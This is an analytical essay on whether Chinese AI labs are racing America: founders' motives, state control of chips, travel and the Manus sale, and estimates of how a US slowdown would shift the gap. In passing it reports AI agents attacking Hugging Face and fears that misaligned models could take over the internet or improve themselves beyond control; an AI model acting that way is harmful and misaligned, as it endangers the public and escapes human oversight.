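On this evidence, engineers talk more about craft and rankings, and founders more about money and purpose. Much of the difference comes from their jobs, since founders have to explain to investors and recruits why the company should exist, while engineers have to account for falling scores.

Engineers are also more sceptical of the mission than founders are. H could name only one person in the Chinese industry who was truly committed to AGI, Liang Wenfeng, though he credited a few younger founders with a technical mission, including Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree. But Afra Wang says that when interviewers ask Wang Xingxing why he builds humanoid robots, he always answers that it makes money. Her group asked one of Unitree's first engineers what he would buy after the company listed on the stock market. He smiled slightly, and when they suggested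 a nice car, he didn't reply.

Researchers and company leaders may also disagree about the United States. Zhang said his colleagues and students shared his view that the gap was growing, but he expected the leaders of Zhipu and MiniMax to insist that they were catching up. Both companies have shareholders who would want to hear that. Zhang was guessing, however, and Tang Jie had expressed much the same doubt just after Zhipu's listing.

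This evidence comes from very few people. Zhang is the only insider here who spoke at length under his own name, and he worked for a company whose survival was not at risk. H is anonymous and spoke before the events of 2026. The visitors usually met only a few people at each company, and less than a third of the spring group spoke Mandarin.

The best example of survival pressure reaching an engineer comes from Zhipu, where an engineer told White that the commercial team was quietly objecting to how much his team gave away. Engineers there saw open work as part of their professional identity, while the sales staff had to find a way to charge for it.

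## What country and state mean to the founders

The engineers foreign visitors met rarely mentioned a contest between countries. Founders deal with the Chinese state much more directly, because officials invite them to meetings, invest in their companies and decide whether they may travel. A founder who talks about serving China may love the country or be using language that officials like to hear. The company may also depend on the government for money or customers, or be following an instruction. These situations can look alike from outside, but only an instruction would mean the company was acting on behalf of the state in its rivalry with the United States.

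### Wanting to help China

Tang Jie has given one of the plainest statements of personal patriotism. He told the writer Mehran Gul that he stayed in China after his doctorate at Tsinghua because he thought he could do something big there, and that in this way "maybe I can help China better". Hindustan Times takes the remark from Gul's book *The New Geography of Innovation*. Tang was explaining a career choice he made long before people spoke of a race in large models. By the 2010s some of his former students were working at leading Silicon Valley companies, so leaving was a realistic option for people with his skills.

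He was remembering the decision years later, and the decision also suited his ambition, but the remark doesn't sound like a slogan. Helping China also doesn't require America to lose, and neither did Liang's wish in 2024 that China should contribute to basic technology. When Tang described his mission on his personal website several years ago, he wrote about teaching machines to think like humans and didn't mention China.

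Afra Wang also found surprisingly little national pride when she toured the labs in spring 2026. She writes in *Mandate of AI* that people there hardly mentioned China's strengths, such as abundant electricity, a large supply of trained people and public optimism about AI. "The best talents are still running away from China," one founder told her. Founders who saw themselves mainly as competitors for their country would probably have boasted more, though those she met may have held back out of politeness to their American guests.

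### Speaking to officials

Liang appeared at the premier's symposium in January 2025. The government had invited him to share his opinions on its policies, according to a Reuters profile carried by Fidelity. The invitation is good evidence that the government was interested in DeepSeek, but few founders could comfortably refuse one, so Liang's attendance is very weak evidence of his own views.

Xi Jinping held a larger meeting for private entrepreneurs on 17 February 2025, the first at such a high level since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). The guests included Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD, Lei Jun of Xiaomi and Wang Xingxing of Unitree. Apparent leaks of their speeches spread online the next day. Trivium China's *Huawei founder says China tech sector in danger* (2025) describes most of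 them as cheerful accounts of achievements, business plans and contributions to the national economy. Either a committed nationalist or an entrepreneur interested only in sales could have given such a speech.

Ren's speech was much darker. He called the technology sector's successes superficial and the next five years a "window of life and death". He also wanted private companies to set the world's technical standards. American sanctions have threatened Huawei for years, and the company profits when China replaces foreign technology with its own, so for Ren the company's survival and the country's technological independence are nearly the same cause, unlike for an AI start-up that would rather buy Nvidia's chips.

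ChinaTalk reports that phrases like "historic mission" slipped out when Liang spoke to investors in May 2026 about how China would escape its dependence on foreign hardware. It concludes that he has more or less settled into the role of national champion, a term for a company that represents its country in an important industry. In ifeng's selection of his remarks in Chinese, he speaks of a "historic opportunity" to replace foreign AI chips.

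The two phrases may come from different parts of the meeting, but they suggest different attitudes. A mission sounds like a duty to the nation, while an opportunity may only be a good moment for business. The transcript is too unreliable to support a firm conclusion from either phrase. A state fund also invested in the round, so Liang may have had an official audience.

### DeepSeek's work with Huawei

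Liang's purchases of Chinese chips are better evidence. He told investors that DeepSeek buys Huawei's Ascend 950 chips mainly to help Huawei improve the software and shared know-how that make its chips easy to use. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of them, fewer than the large internet companies received.

He acknowledged that Huawei was two years behind Nvidia and that it takes four Huawei chips to do the work of one from Nvidia. He expected Huawei to deliver a system in the second half of 2026 that could replace one Nvidia had released two years earlier, but at a somewhat higher price. He also expected Huawei's chips to use too much electricity to be worth running after about three years. By his ratio, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 from Nvidia. He said this was too few to train DeepSeek's next model but enough to get Huawei's ecosystem working, according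 to United Daily News' *陸國產AI晶片落後美兩年*.

Liang also gave a commercial explanation for buying chips that can't train the next model, though doing so looks like a service to the nation. He said Chinese chips would have a hard time replacing Nvidia's in a normal market, but companies can't get Nvidia's, so they all have to use Chinese ones. Buying them may have slowed DeepSeek down as well as cost it money, since Afra Wang had read that the company delayed its V4 model while it moved its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

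On that reasoning, a company that helps Huawei now can expect a better supply of chips later. The planned data centre in Inner Mongolia supports this explanation. It will hold at least ten times as many Huawei chips as Liang mentioned in May, equivalent to roughly 40,000 Nvidia chips by his ratio. DeepSeek evidently expects to rely on Huawei for much of its expansion, so it now has both national and commercial reasons to help Huawei. In ChinaTalk's view, Liang doesn't want DeepSeek to be openly part of "China, Inc." but sees value in supporting Beijing's wish for technological independence. He also had to reassure investors, who asked more about training on Chinese chips than about any other subject.

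Some companies are apparently required to buy from Huawei. When Afra Wang asked one founder whether his company used Huawei at all, he said it had to buy from Huawei but "we don't use Huawei chips". He did not say who required it, and Wang does not name him. His answer is still the clearest example any founder gives of real direction by the state, and it also shows how a company can comply without changing its research.

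Paying for chips that it leaves idle makes it harder for a start-up short of cash to survive. If the practice is common, it also makes sales figures misleading. Chinese chipmakers have 41% of the domestic market for AI chips, according to the research firm IDC, cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, but the share of AI work that runs on Chinese chips may be smaller.

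### Whose money it is

Kai-Fu Lee's claim that Chinese companies are "venture funded just like the American companies", which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, depends partly on who their investors are.

Many investors across the industry have government ties. They took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, counting any deal they joined, however small their share. In the first half of 2026, nearly half of all equity investment in China went into AI, and most of that came from government-backed funds, according to an association of state-owned enterprises cited by Hindustan Times. If both parts are right, government-backed money for AI made up roughly a quarter or more of all equity investment in the country. The total probably includes areas besides foundation models, such as chips and robots, so it doesn't show how much of the model companies' funding came from the state.

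DeepSeek's first funding round fits Lee's description much better. The investor list in 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* shows that the state's AI fund supplied only about 2% of the money, for roughly 0.25% of the company. In May, Afra Wang named another state fund, which finances the chip industry, as DeepSeek's lead investor, but the final list doesn't support this.

The AI fund has voting rights but too few shares to outvote anyone. Its stake may still give officials a closer view of the company or show other agencies that DeepSeek has official approval. Beijing can influence DeepSeek far more through its power over stock market listings and travel than through this shareholding.

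Zhipu owes more to the state. Tang founded it after Beijing decided in 2018 to let researchers at state universities and institutes start companies. State-backed funds invested in it alongside technology companies and private venture capitalists. Central and local governments were also early customers of the start-ups building AI models. A company with few other buyers might need a government contract to earn enough to attract its next investor.

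According to ChinaTalk, many businesses and government bodies connected DeepSeek's R1 to their internal systems in 2025, though much of this was a passing fashion. The model's licence let them run it on their own machines without paying DeepSeek, so government use probably helped the company's reputation more than its income.

Government-backed funds supply so much of the industry's capital that "just like the American companies" goes too far, though Lee is right that private investors matter. Besides a financial return, such a fund may want jobs in its province or more business for Chinese chipmakers. Private investors and Alibaba back Lee's company, 01.AI, so his experience may not be typical.

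State investment doesn't remove the pressure to survive either. In The Low Down's translation, Liang makes his remark about not getting a cent from the government while explaining that DeepSeek has to earn money, unlike Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T. The state fund's investment doesn't contradict him, because a shareholder expects a return. But his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing simply pays the bills of China's leading AI company.

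### Manus leaves China, and comes back

Commercial interests also lead founders to distance themselves from the state. MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, and Afra Wang noticed that the labs she visited were working hard on their English-language presence on X. A company that wants American or European customers gains little by presenting itself as an instrument of Chinese power. Some founders, most of all the makers of Manus, have moved abroad or played down where their companies came from.

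The founders of Manus started their company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 they launched Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports on its own. That summer they rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times the start-up's earlier valuation. Chinese authorities began investigating almost immediately, although Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country during the investigation. By late April 2026 Beijing had blocked the deal on national security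 grounds and ordered the companies to undo it.

Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus four months after its completion was messy. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out, while the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created with the service since Meta's purchase, and gave them until 23 August to save it. It blamed "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" and did not mention China.

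TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that by the beginning of September Manus was independent again under its original founders. They now call it an "independent agent lab". It was still unclear who would own it, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions that could make Tencent the largest shareholder. If that happened, founders who had left China and sold their company to Meta would have a Chinese technology giant as their largest shareholder.

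Afra Wang describes the Singapore company as an attempt to launder Manus's Chinese origins. The founders might reply that they only wanted access to foreign customers and capital. Either way, they can't have thought of their work mainly as a contribution to China's contest with the United States, because they sold it to one of America's largest AI developers. Manus is only one company, and it was known for an agent rather than foundation models. But the case shows that founders and the state can see the same company differently, since the founders saw Manus as a business they could sell, while Beijing treated it as technology and talent that China was about to lose.

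### Limits on travel and deals

Beijing's limits on individual founders began as advice. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly told AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States, because they feared data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*) that by May 2026 selected people, including start-up founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before any trip abroad.

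China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies. It is unusual for the government to control the travel of people at private firms, and to choose them by their importance to the country instead of their rank. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the rules cover.

In September the government extended the travel approval requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Officials planned to add more names over time. Families can still travel if they get approval, but the requirement gives affected founders a strong reason not to displease the officials who grant it.

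Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) explains that they let the authorities stop people from leaving China on suspicion of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) notes that Washington and Beijing had each accused the other in recent months of stealing its technology. The exit-ban rules apply well beyond AI and also alarmed foreign companies and ordinary citizens. Their wording is broad enough to worry a founder planning to move a company abroad or sell it to a foreign buyer.

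After the Manus purchase, Beijing also moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms. In July 2026 it was consulting companies about how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and leading start-ups, according to a Financial Times headline in a Hoover Institution list. Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits were not necessarily a response to Manus, though officials grew more worried about losing technology and talent after the deal.

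With these measures the state does direct companies, and it makes it harder for young ones to survive. A start-up that can't sell itself to an American company, or take much American money, depends more on Chinese investors, many of them government-backed, and on the stock market. Its founders also lose a sale to an American company as a way out if the business fails. The limits may even encourage the departures they are meant to prevent, because they give ambitious engineers a reason to go abroad before they become important enough to need permission to leave.

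### Who decides what AI is for

Afra Wang offers a broader explanation of why Chinese founders and researchers say so little about the future of humanity. She argues that every society decides who may define the future before it decides who will build it. In Silicon Valley the industry's wealthy leaders have taken on that role, while in China the state defines the future and uses AI companies, among other means, to carry out its plans. She calls this authority the "mandate of AI".

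Her evidence comes partly from government planning. The AI Plus initiative and the five-year plan of March 2026 treat AI as a means of upgrading the whole economy, and describe it in the terms the state already uses for industrial development. She infers from this an unwritten social contract in which companies build the technology, while the state, along with the universities and institutes it funds, deals with AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the meaning of human life. She therefore rejects the idea that Chinese engineers are silent on these questions because of national temperament.

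She also connects the contract to what people expect AI to become. Drawing on the writer Zilan Qian, she contrasts an American vision of software that repeatedly improves itself with a Chinese vision of intelligence that works in the physical world, in factories and hospitals. Self-improving AI would give enormous power to the lab that built it, whereas the state can more easily fit robots and factory systems into a plan.

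Liang's ideas support only part of this, because he holds both visions. He expects models to learn continually and then develop their own successors, which is close to the vision she considers American. But he also told investors that DeepSeek's final destination might be robots, because ordinary people need help with physical tasks more than they need a computer.

Founders also speak about purpose more freely than Wang's social contract would suggest. Yang Zhilin has connected AGI with the future of human civilisation, and Tang defended open models just after reports that Beijing might restrict them. Wang's argument fits political and social questions better. A founder can safely say that AI will help humanity, but it is much riskier to say how the government should treat the workers AI replaces.

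Even where the state has a plan, companies may not follow it. Wang visited Xiongan, the new city south-west of Beijing that the government designed as a centre of finance and innovation. She found gleaming towers with very few residents, and no prominent AI company had moved there.

### Less reason to speak, or less freedom

If the state decides what AI is for, founders have less need to present their work as part of a national contest. They don't have to persuade the government that AI matters, because the government has already put it at the centre of its economic plans. Talk of a national contest would also frighten foreign customers and give Washington a reason to tighten its restrictions. A founder could still win funds by appealing to national rivalry, as Ren did on behalf of the whole technology sector, but that incentive is probably weaker than the commercial reasons to keep quiet.

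Lack of freedom is a less convincing explanation for this particular silence, because a founder who feared officials would be more likely to exaggerate his patriotism than to hide it. However, Xi publicly promotes openness and shared development in AI, so boasting about beating America could clash with the official message.

The order of events also counts against fear as the main cause. In 2023 and 2024, before the reported travel limits and before any state fund had invested in his company, Liang explained DeepSeek's goal without referring to a contest with the United States. He didn't describe such a contest at a private meeting with investors in 2026 either, though the audience was too large for him to be sure his remarks would stay private.

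Founders' lack of freedom to speak affects what they say in public far more when the subject is the Chinese state. Those who told Afra Wang about compulsory purchases from Huawei and talented people leaving China spoke anonymously, and the 2026 travel rules give other founders more reason to keep such complaints to themselves. The public record is therefore a poor guide to what founders think of the Chinese government, though it is a fairly good guide to how often they think in terms of beating America.

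## How the American account differs, and what its argument against slowing down needs

American leaders talk much more about beating China than Chinese founders do about beating America. In January 2025, the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026. In the summer of 2025, the White House released an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title and a first line about a race for global dominance.

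### What American leaders say the race is for

Officials kept to this language in 2026. In June, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) opened with recordings of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying he wanted to keep America's lead and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". When the heads of several AI labs asked for slower progress in September, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium, and that AI companies can regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, citing Reuters).

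These leaders disagree about how close the race is. Trump says America leads "by a lot" and Bessent says China trails substantially. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. They all conclude that America should keep going fast, although a large lead could equally suggest that it has room to slow down.

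They also disagree about what winning would mean. Transformer describes how people around the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would stay dominant. Several of Trump's advisers reject this. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". That describes an ongoing contest for market share, which a country can lose one year and win back later, so this version gives much less support to the claim that a pause would be fatal.

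### How companies have used the race

Transformer traces the lobbying back to at least 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors.

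In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan in 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

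Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says America must keep advanced chips from China to win, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. R. David Edelman of MIT, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, told Brookings that the race often serves to justify American policy after the fact.

The race may still be real, since a company can profit from a true claim. Transformer's article also has a point of view, because its writer co-wrote the academic paper that much of it relies on. But the article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which it names among the organisations that shaped Biden's policy.

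### Americans who want a slower race

A congressional commission had recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In March 2025, within two months of his advertisement, Wang opposed this kind of race in a paper with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher. They argued that such a project might provoke China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's summary, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*.

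A bigger change came on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had argued for years that democracies should build powerful AI before authoritarian states. His reasons for slowing down were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned models might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet.

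Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not propose to stop training models. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis soon expressed support.

But Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He and Trump therefore agree that America needs a lead, but disagree about whether it can safely use up some of it.

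Some politicians go further. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill with two academics from North American universities and two from China. Pekingnology describes the event as an argument against treating advanced AI as another front in the competition with China. Conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The public also seems uneasy about the industry. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article from October 2026, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which three in four Americans felt that AI companies do too little to keep their products from causing serious harm. But people can hold that view and still want America to stay ahead.

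### Is the race a fiction?

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer statement of the same argument. According to that statement, a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of this one. The actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh also fears that believing in the race could create one, if each country speeds up because it expects the other to.

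Much in Chinese policy supports this view. Transformer points out that the AI Plus initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize control of the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. Kyle Chan told Brookings that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they take AI very seriously but mainly want to use it throughout the economy. The Wire China calls the AGI race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative".

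Some evidence supports the other side. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that China's top state-funded institutes are looking for their own route to AGI by letting AI learn from real surroundings, with the city of Wuhan as a test site. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI. Edelman thinks a race is more deeply built into Chinese politics and economics than into America's, although he dislikes the word "race". The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two real AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

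Critics of the race can fairly call the idea of a Chinese national sprint to reach AGI first a fiction, at least so far. But the rivalry between the two states is real, as the chip controls and travel limits show, and Chinese labs are plainly trying to catch up. The table separates the two American versions of the race from what the founders describe.

| | American race to AGI | American race for markets | Chinese founders |
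|---|---|---|---|
| Main rival | The Chinese Communist Party and the labs it could direct | Chinese suppliers of chips and models | ByteDance and other large Chinese companies, each other, and the American leaders |
| What they compete for | AGI or superintelligence | Worldwide use of American technology | Customers, staff and chips; for several founders, also AGI |
| Finish line | Yes: the first to arrive keeps the lead | None | Rarely mentioned |
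| What losing means | An authoritarian state dominates the world | Other countries depend on Chinese technology | No money for the next model, or the best people leave |
| Dangers they mention | Chinese dominance; for some, also loss of control and misuse | Regulation that slows American companies | Very few in public |

### What people in China say about danger

Founders say the least about the dangers of AGI. ChinaTalk noticed that the subject never came up in the four hours Liang spent with DeepSeek's investors. The investors had come to hear about DeepSeek's prospects, so the silence is weak evidence of what he thinks in private. But he talked about chips, company culture and the future of robots, and he expects models to start improving themselves, so he had an obvious opportunity to raise the dangers.

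Yang Zhilin mentioned fear at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026 only to argue against giving in to it. According to ChinaTalk, he quoted a conversation with Kimi that also included the view that people cannot let fear stop progress. In his memo on openness, Tang treats safety as a reason to publish models, which also suits his company.

Researchers have spoken more openly. Liang sent Chen Deli, a senior researcher, to the November 2025 conference in Wuzhen in his place. Chen voiced concern there about AI's impact, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025).

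Liu Shengyu, also of DeepSeek, went much further in a September 2026 blog post, partly translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run a model efficiently, and expects AI to match his work within six months to a year. He says he keeps going because other companies would develop their models and end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". This is almost the same as the American argument against slowing down, except that Liu applies it to companies and careers.

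Liu also cares who controls the strongest AI. He fears a future in which a few companies hold most of the resources and only a tiny minority can use the best models. He especially distrusts Anthropic, and compared its reaching AGI first to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Online comments overwhelmingly supported him, and DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Altman had named a similar danger, that one person or company could hold too much power. Liu's post is the clearest sign that some Chinese builders think it matters who reaches AGI first. But his remedy is to give everyone cheap, open models, and he doesn't ask for a Chinese victory.

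Academics discuss loss of control more openly. Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua, told the AGI-Next audience that people want AI to do ever harder tasks but fear it will surpass them. He said company leaders needn't yet worry about conscious machines, but must think about governance and about alignment, which means making AI act as people intend. He doubted that humans, who can be greedy and deceptive, are the right standard for machines. He thought governing researchers and users was more important than governing machines.

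In June 2026 a WIRED reporter found experts in Beijing as alarmed as those in America (*I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*). The reporter attended a large conference with sessions on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors. Experts who attend such sessions are probably more worried than the average engineer.

Officials worry about AI too, though often about other things. Some compared Anthropic's Mythos to a nuclear weapon. China's standards agency, working with the internet regulator, has said that AI development needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. On 12 September 2026, the same day as Amodei's essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article that put the security of the political system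 above everything else. He also accused certain countries of using national security as an excuse to keep technology from others.

Beijing rejected Amodei's plan within two days. Its suspicion is understandable, since the same essay had asked for both restraint at home and tighter chip controls on China. The state-run China Daily said the American companies wanted to "blunt China's AI advance", but it also called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

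Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, asks why a government that censors video games has not already slowed AI research. Either its leaders don't expect AI to escape control soon, or they think falling further behind is the greater danger. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing won't give up a useful technology just because another country fears hypothetical harms. Officials were considering restrictions on open models in July, but a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* found it unclear whether these came from concern about alignment or about leaking know-how.

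### Do Chinese labs want a decisive lead?

The argument that America can't slow down, because China won't, depends on four claims: Chinese labs are seeking a decisive lead, they could gain one if American labs slowed down, they could keep up their pace without American progress to follow, and coming second would be worse than the extra risk of hurrying.

Founders have said very little to support the claim that they want a decisive lead. Liang's aim in May 2026 was to be three to six months behind, and most founders talk about customers and costs. The companies also lack the money to pursue such a lead. Transformer puts Zhipu's total funding, including its January listing, at about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

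But several founders do want AGI, and Liang expects models that can improve themselves. A lab that builds such a model could gain a decisive lead even if it hadn't wanted one. Liang's modest target is what he thinks DeepSeek can reach with the chips it has, and he might well raise it if DeepSeek had more.

Founders also don't speak for the state. Beijing can stop them from travelling or selling their companies, and it could probably take control of a lab whose model it considered vital. It could also change its mind quickly. Transformer wrote in May that Chinese policymakers treat AI more like electricity than a nuclear weapon, but the officials who compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon evidently saw at least some AI differently.

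American policy could help cause such a change. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese technologists, who until recently felt they had a lot in common with Americans, are furious to discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Their intentions today are therefore a poor guarantee of their intentions later, and racing could itself create the opponent that the United States is racing to defeat.

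A change of policy would take time to have any effect, because Beijing would have to gather chips from competing companies and find many more. Outsiders would probably notice. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that China allows itself ten years to catch up in chip production, and argues that its leaders would be less relaxed if they believed in superintelligence.

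The claim about intentions is therefore a weak description of Chinese labs in 2026, but the argument against slowing down doesn't depend on it. The argument requires only that Beijing would use a decisive lead if a Chinese lab happened to gain one, which is much harder to deny.

### Could China keep its pace if America slowed?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* has the most useful estimates. It puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American labs, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. The difference comes from distillation, cheaper training data, published ideas, and methods that American labs have already shown to work. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind, and who can stay close with much less effort but loses the advantage when trying to overtake.

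These estimates show roughly what a slowdown would do. If American labs progressed at half their usual speed for a year, they would end it six months short of where they would otherwise have been. If Chinese labs somehow kept their present speed, they would close almost the whole gap. If they had to rely only on their own work, the gap would grow a little, because they would lose the benefit of following American labs. The table uses the middle of each range.

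| American slowdown | If Chinese labs keep their present speed | If Chinese labs have only their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Half speed for one year | America leads by half a month | America leads by 7.5 months |
| Half speed for two years | China leads by 5.5 months | America leads by 1.5 months |

The result would probably lie between the two columns. American labs would still release models that Chinese labs could learn from, but less often, and Chinese labs would learn less from them as they caught up. America therefore looks unlikely to lose its lead by slowing down for one year. It might lose it by slowing down for two, but that depends heavily on how much Chinese labs' progress relies on American progress.

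The computing gap supports the same conclusion. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk cites a calculation by the think tank IFP that this advantage alone should put American labs 13 months ahead, and that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about half of that. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, each adds a little over three months. If American labs gave up half their compute, their 13-month advantage would shrink to just under ten months. If Chinese labs still recovered half of that, America would lead by about five months instead of six and a half. ChinaTalk likewise expects limits on compute to reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

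ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make American labs hold finished models back for longer. The delay wouldn't slow research inside those labs, but it would leave Chinese labs with older models to copy. If the delay lasted six months, and following American releases saved Chinese labs six months, it would set them back about as much as the public, and the real gap between American and Chinese labs might even widen.

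Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to doubt all these figures, because they assume that both sides progress steadily. If American labs stopped letting AI do their research while a Chinese lab let it do as much as possible, the Chinese lab might speed up. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese labs trail American ones least in coding by AI agents, which makes up most of automated research. Liang believes that continual learning needs few chips, and a Chinese lab that discovered how to do it would not have to wait for an American method.

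Followers can become leaders, as China did in electric cars and, in Yang Qiang's example, with WeChat. But in both cases Chinese companies could buy most of what they needed, and they can't buy the best AI chips. Automated researchers also need computing power, both to run on and to test their ideas. If a Chinese rival came close, an American lab with far more computing power could resume its old speed, provided it noticed in time. At present it probably would notice, because Chinese labs tend to release their models soon after finishing them.

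Many Americans believe China has other advantages that would help it overtake the United States. Qian examines several of them in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. Famous researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so labs in both countries train their models mostly on the same Western material.

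China may do better at putting AI to use. Edelman says that while Americans look for high scores, Chinese companies are "wiring the factory floor", and Astral Codex Ten says China is most likely to dominate in applications. That could matter a lot for industry and weapons. But American labs wouldn't prevent it by training the next model sooner, so it is a weak argument against slowing down at the frontier.

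On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a threshold, any lead can seem too small to risk. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, but the present lead is less than a year.

### Is coming second worse than the added risk?

The case against coming second is serious. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm its rivals, and China built it first, the rest of the world would be at the mercy of a government that suppresses dissent at home. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake. Someone who believes this could reasonably accept a good deal of risk to keep China from building it first.

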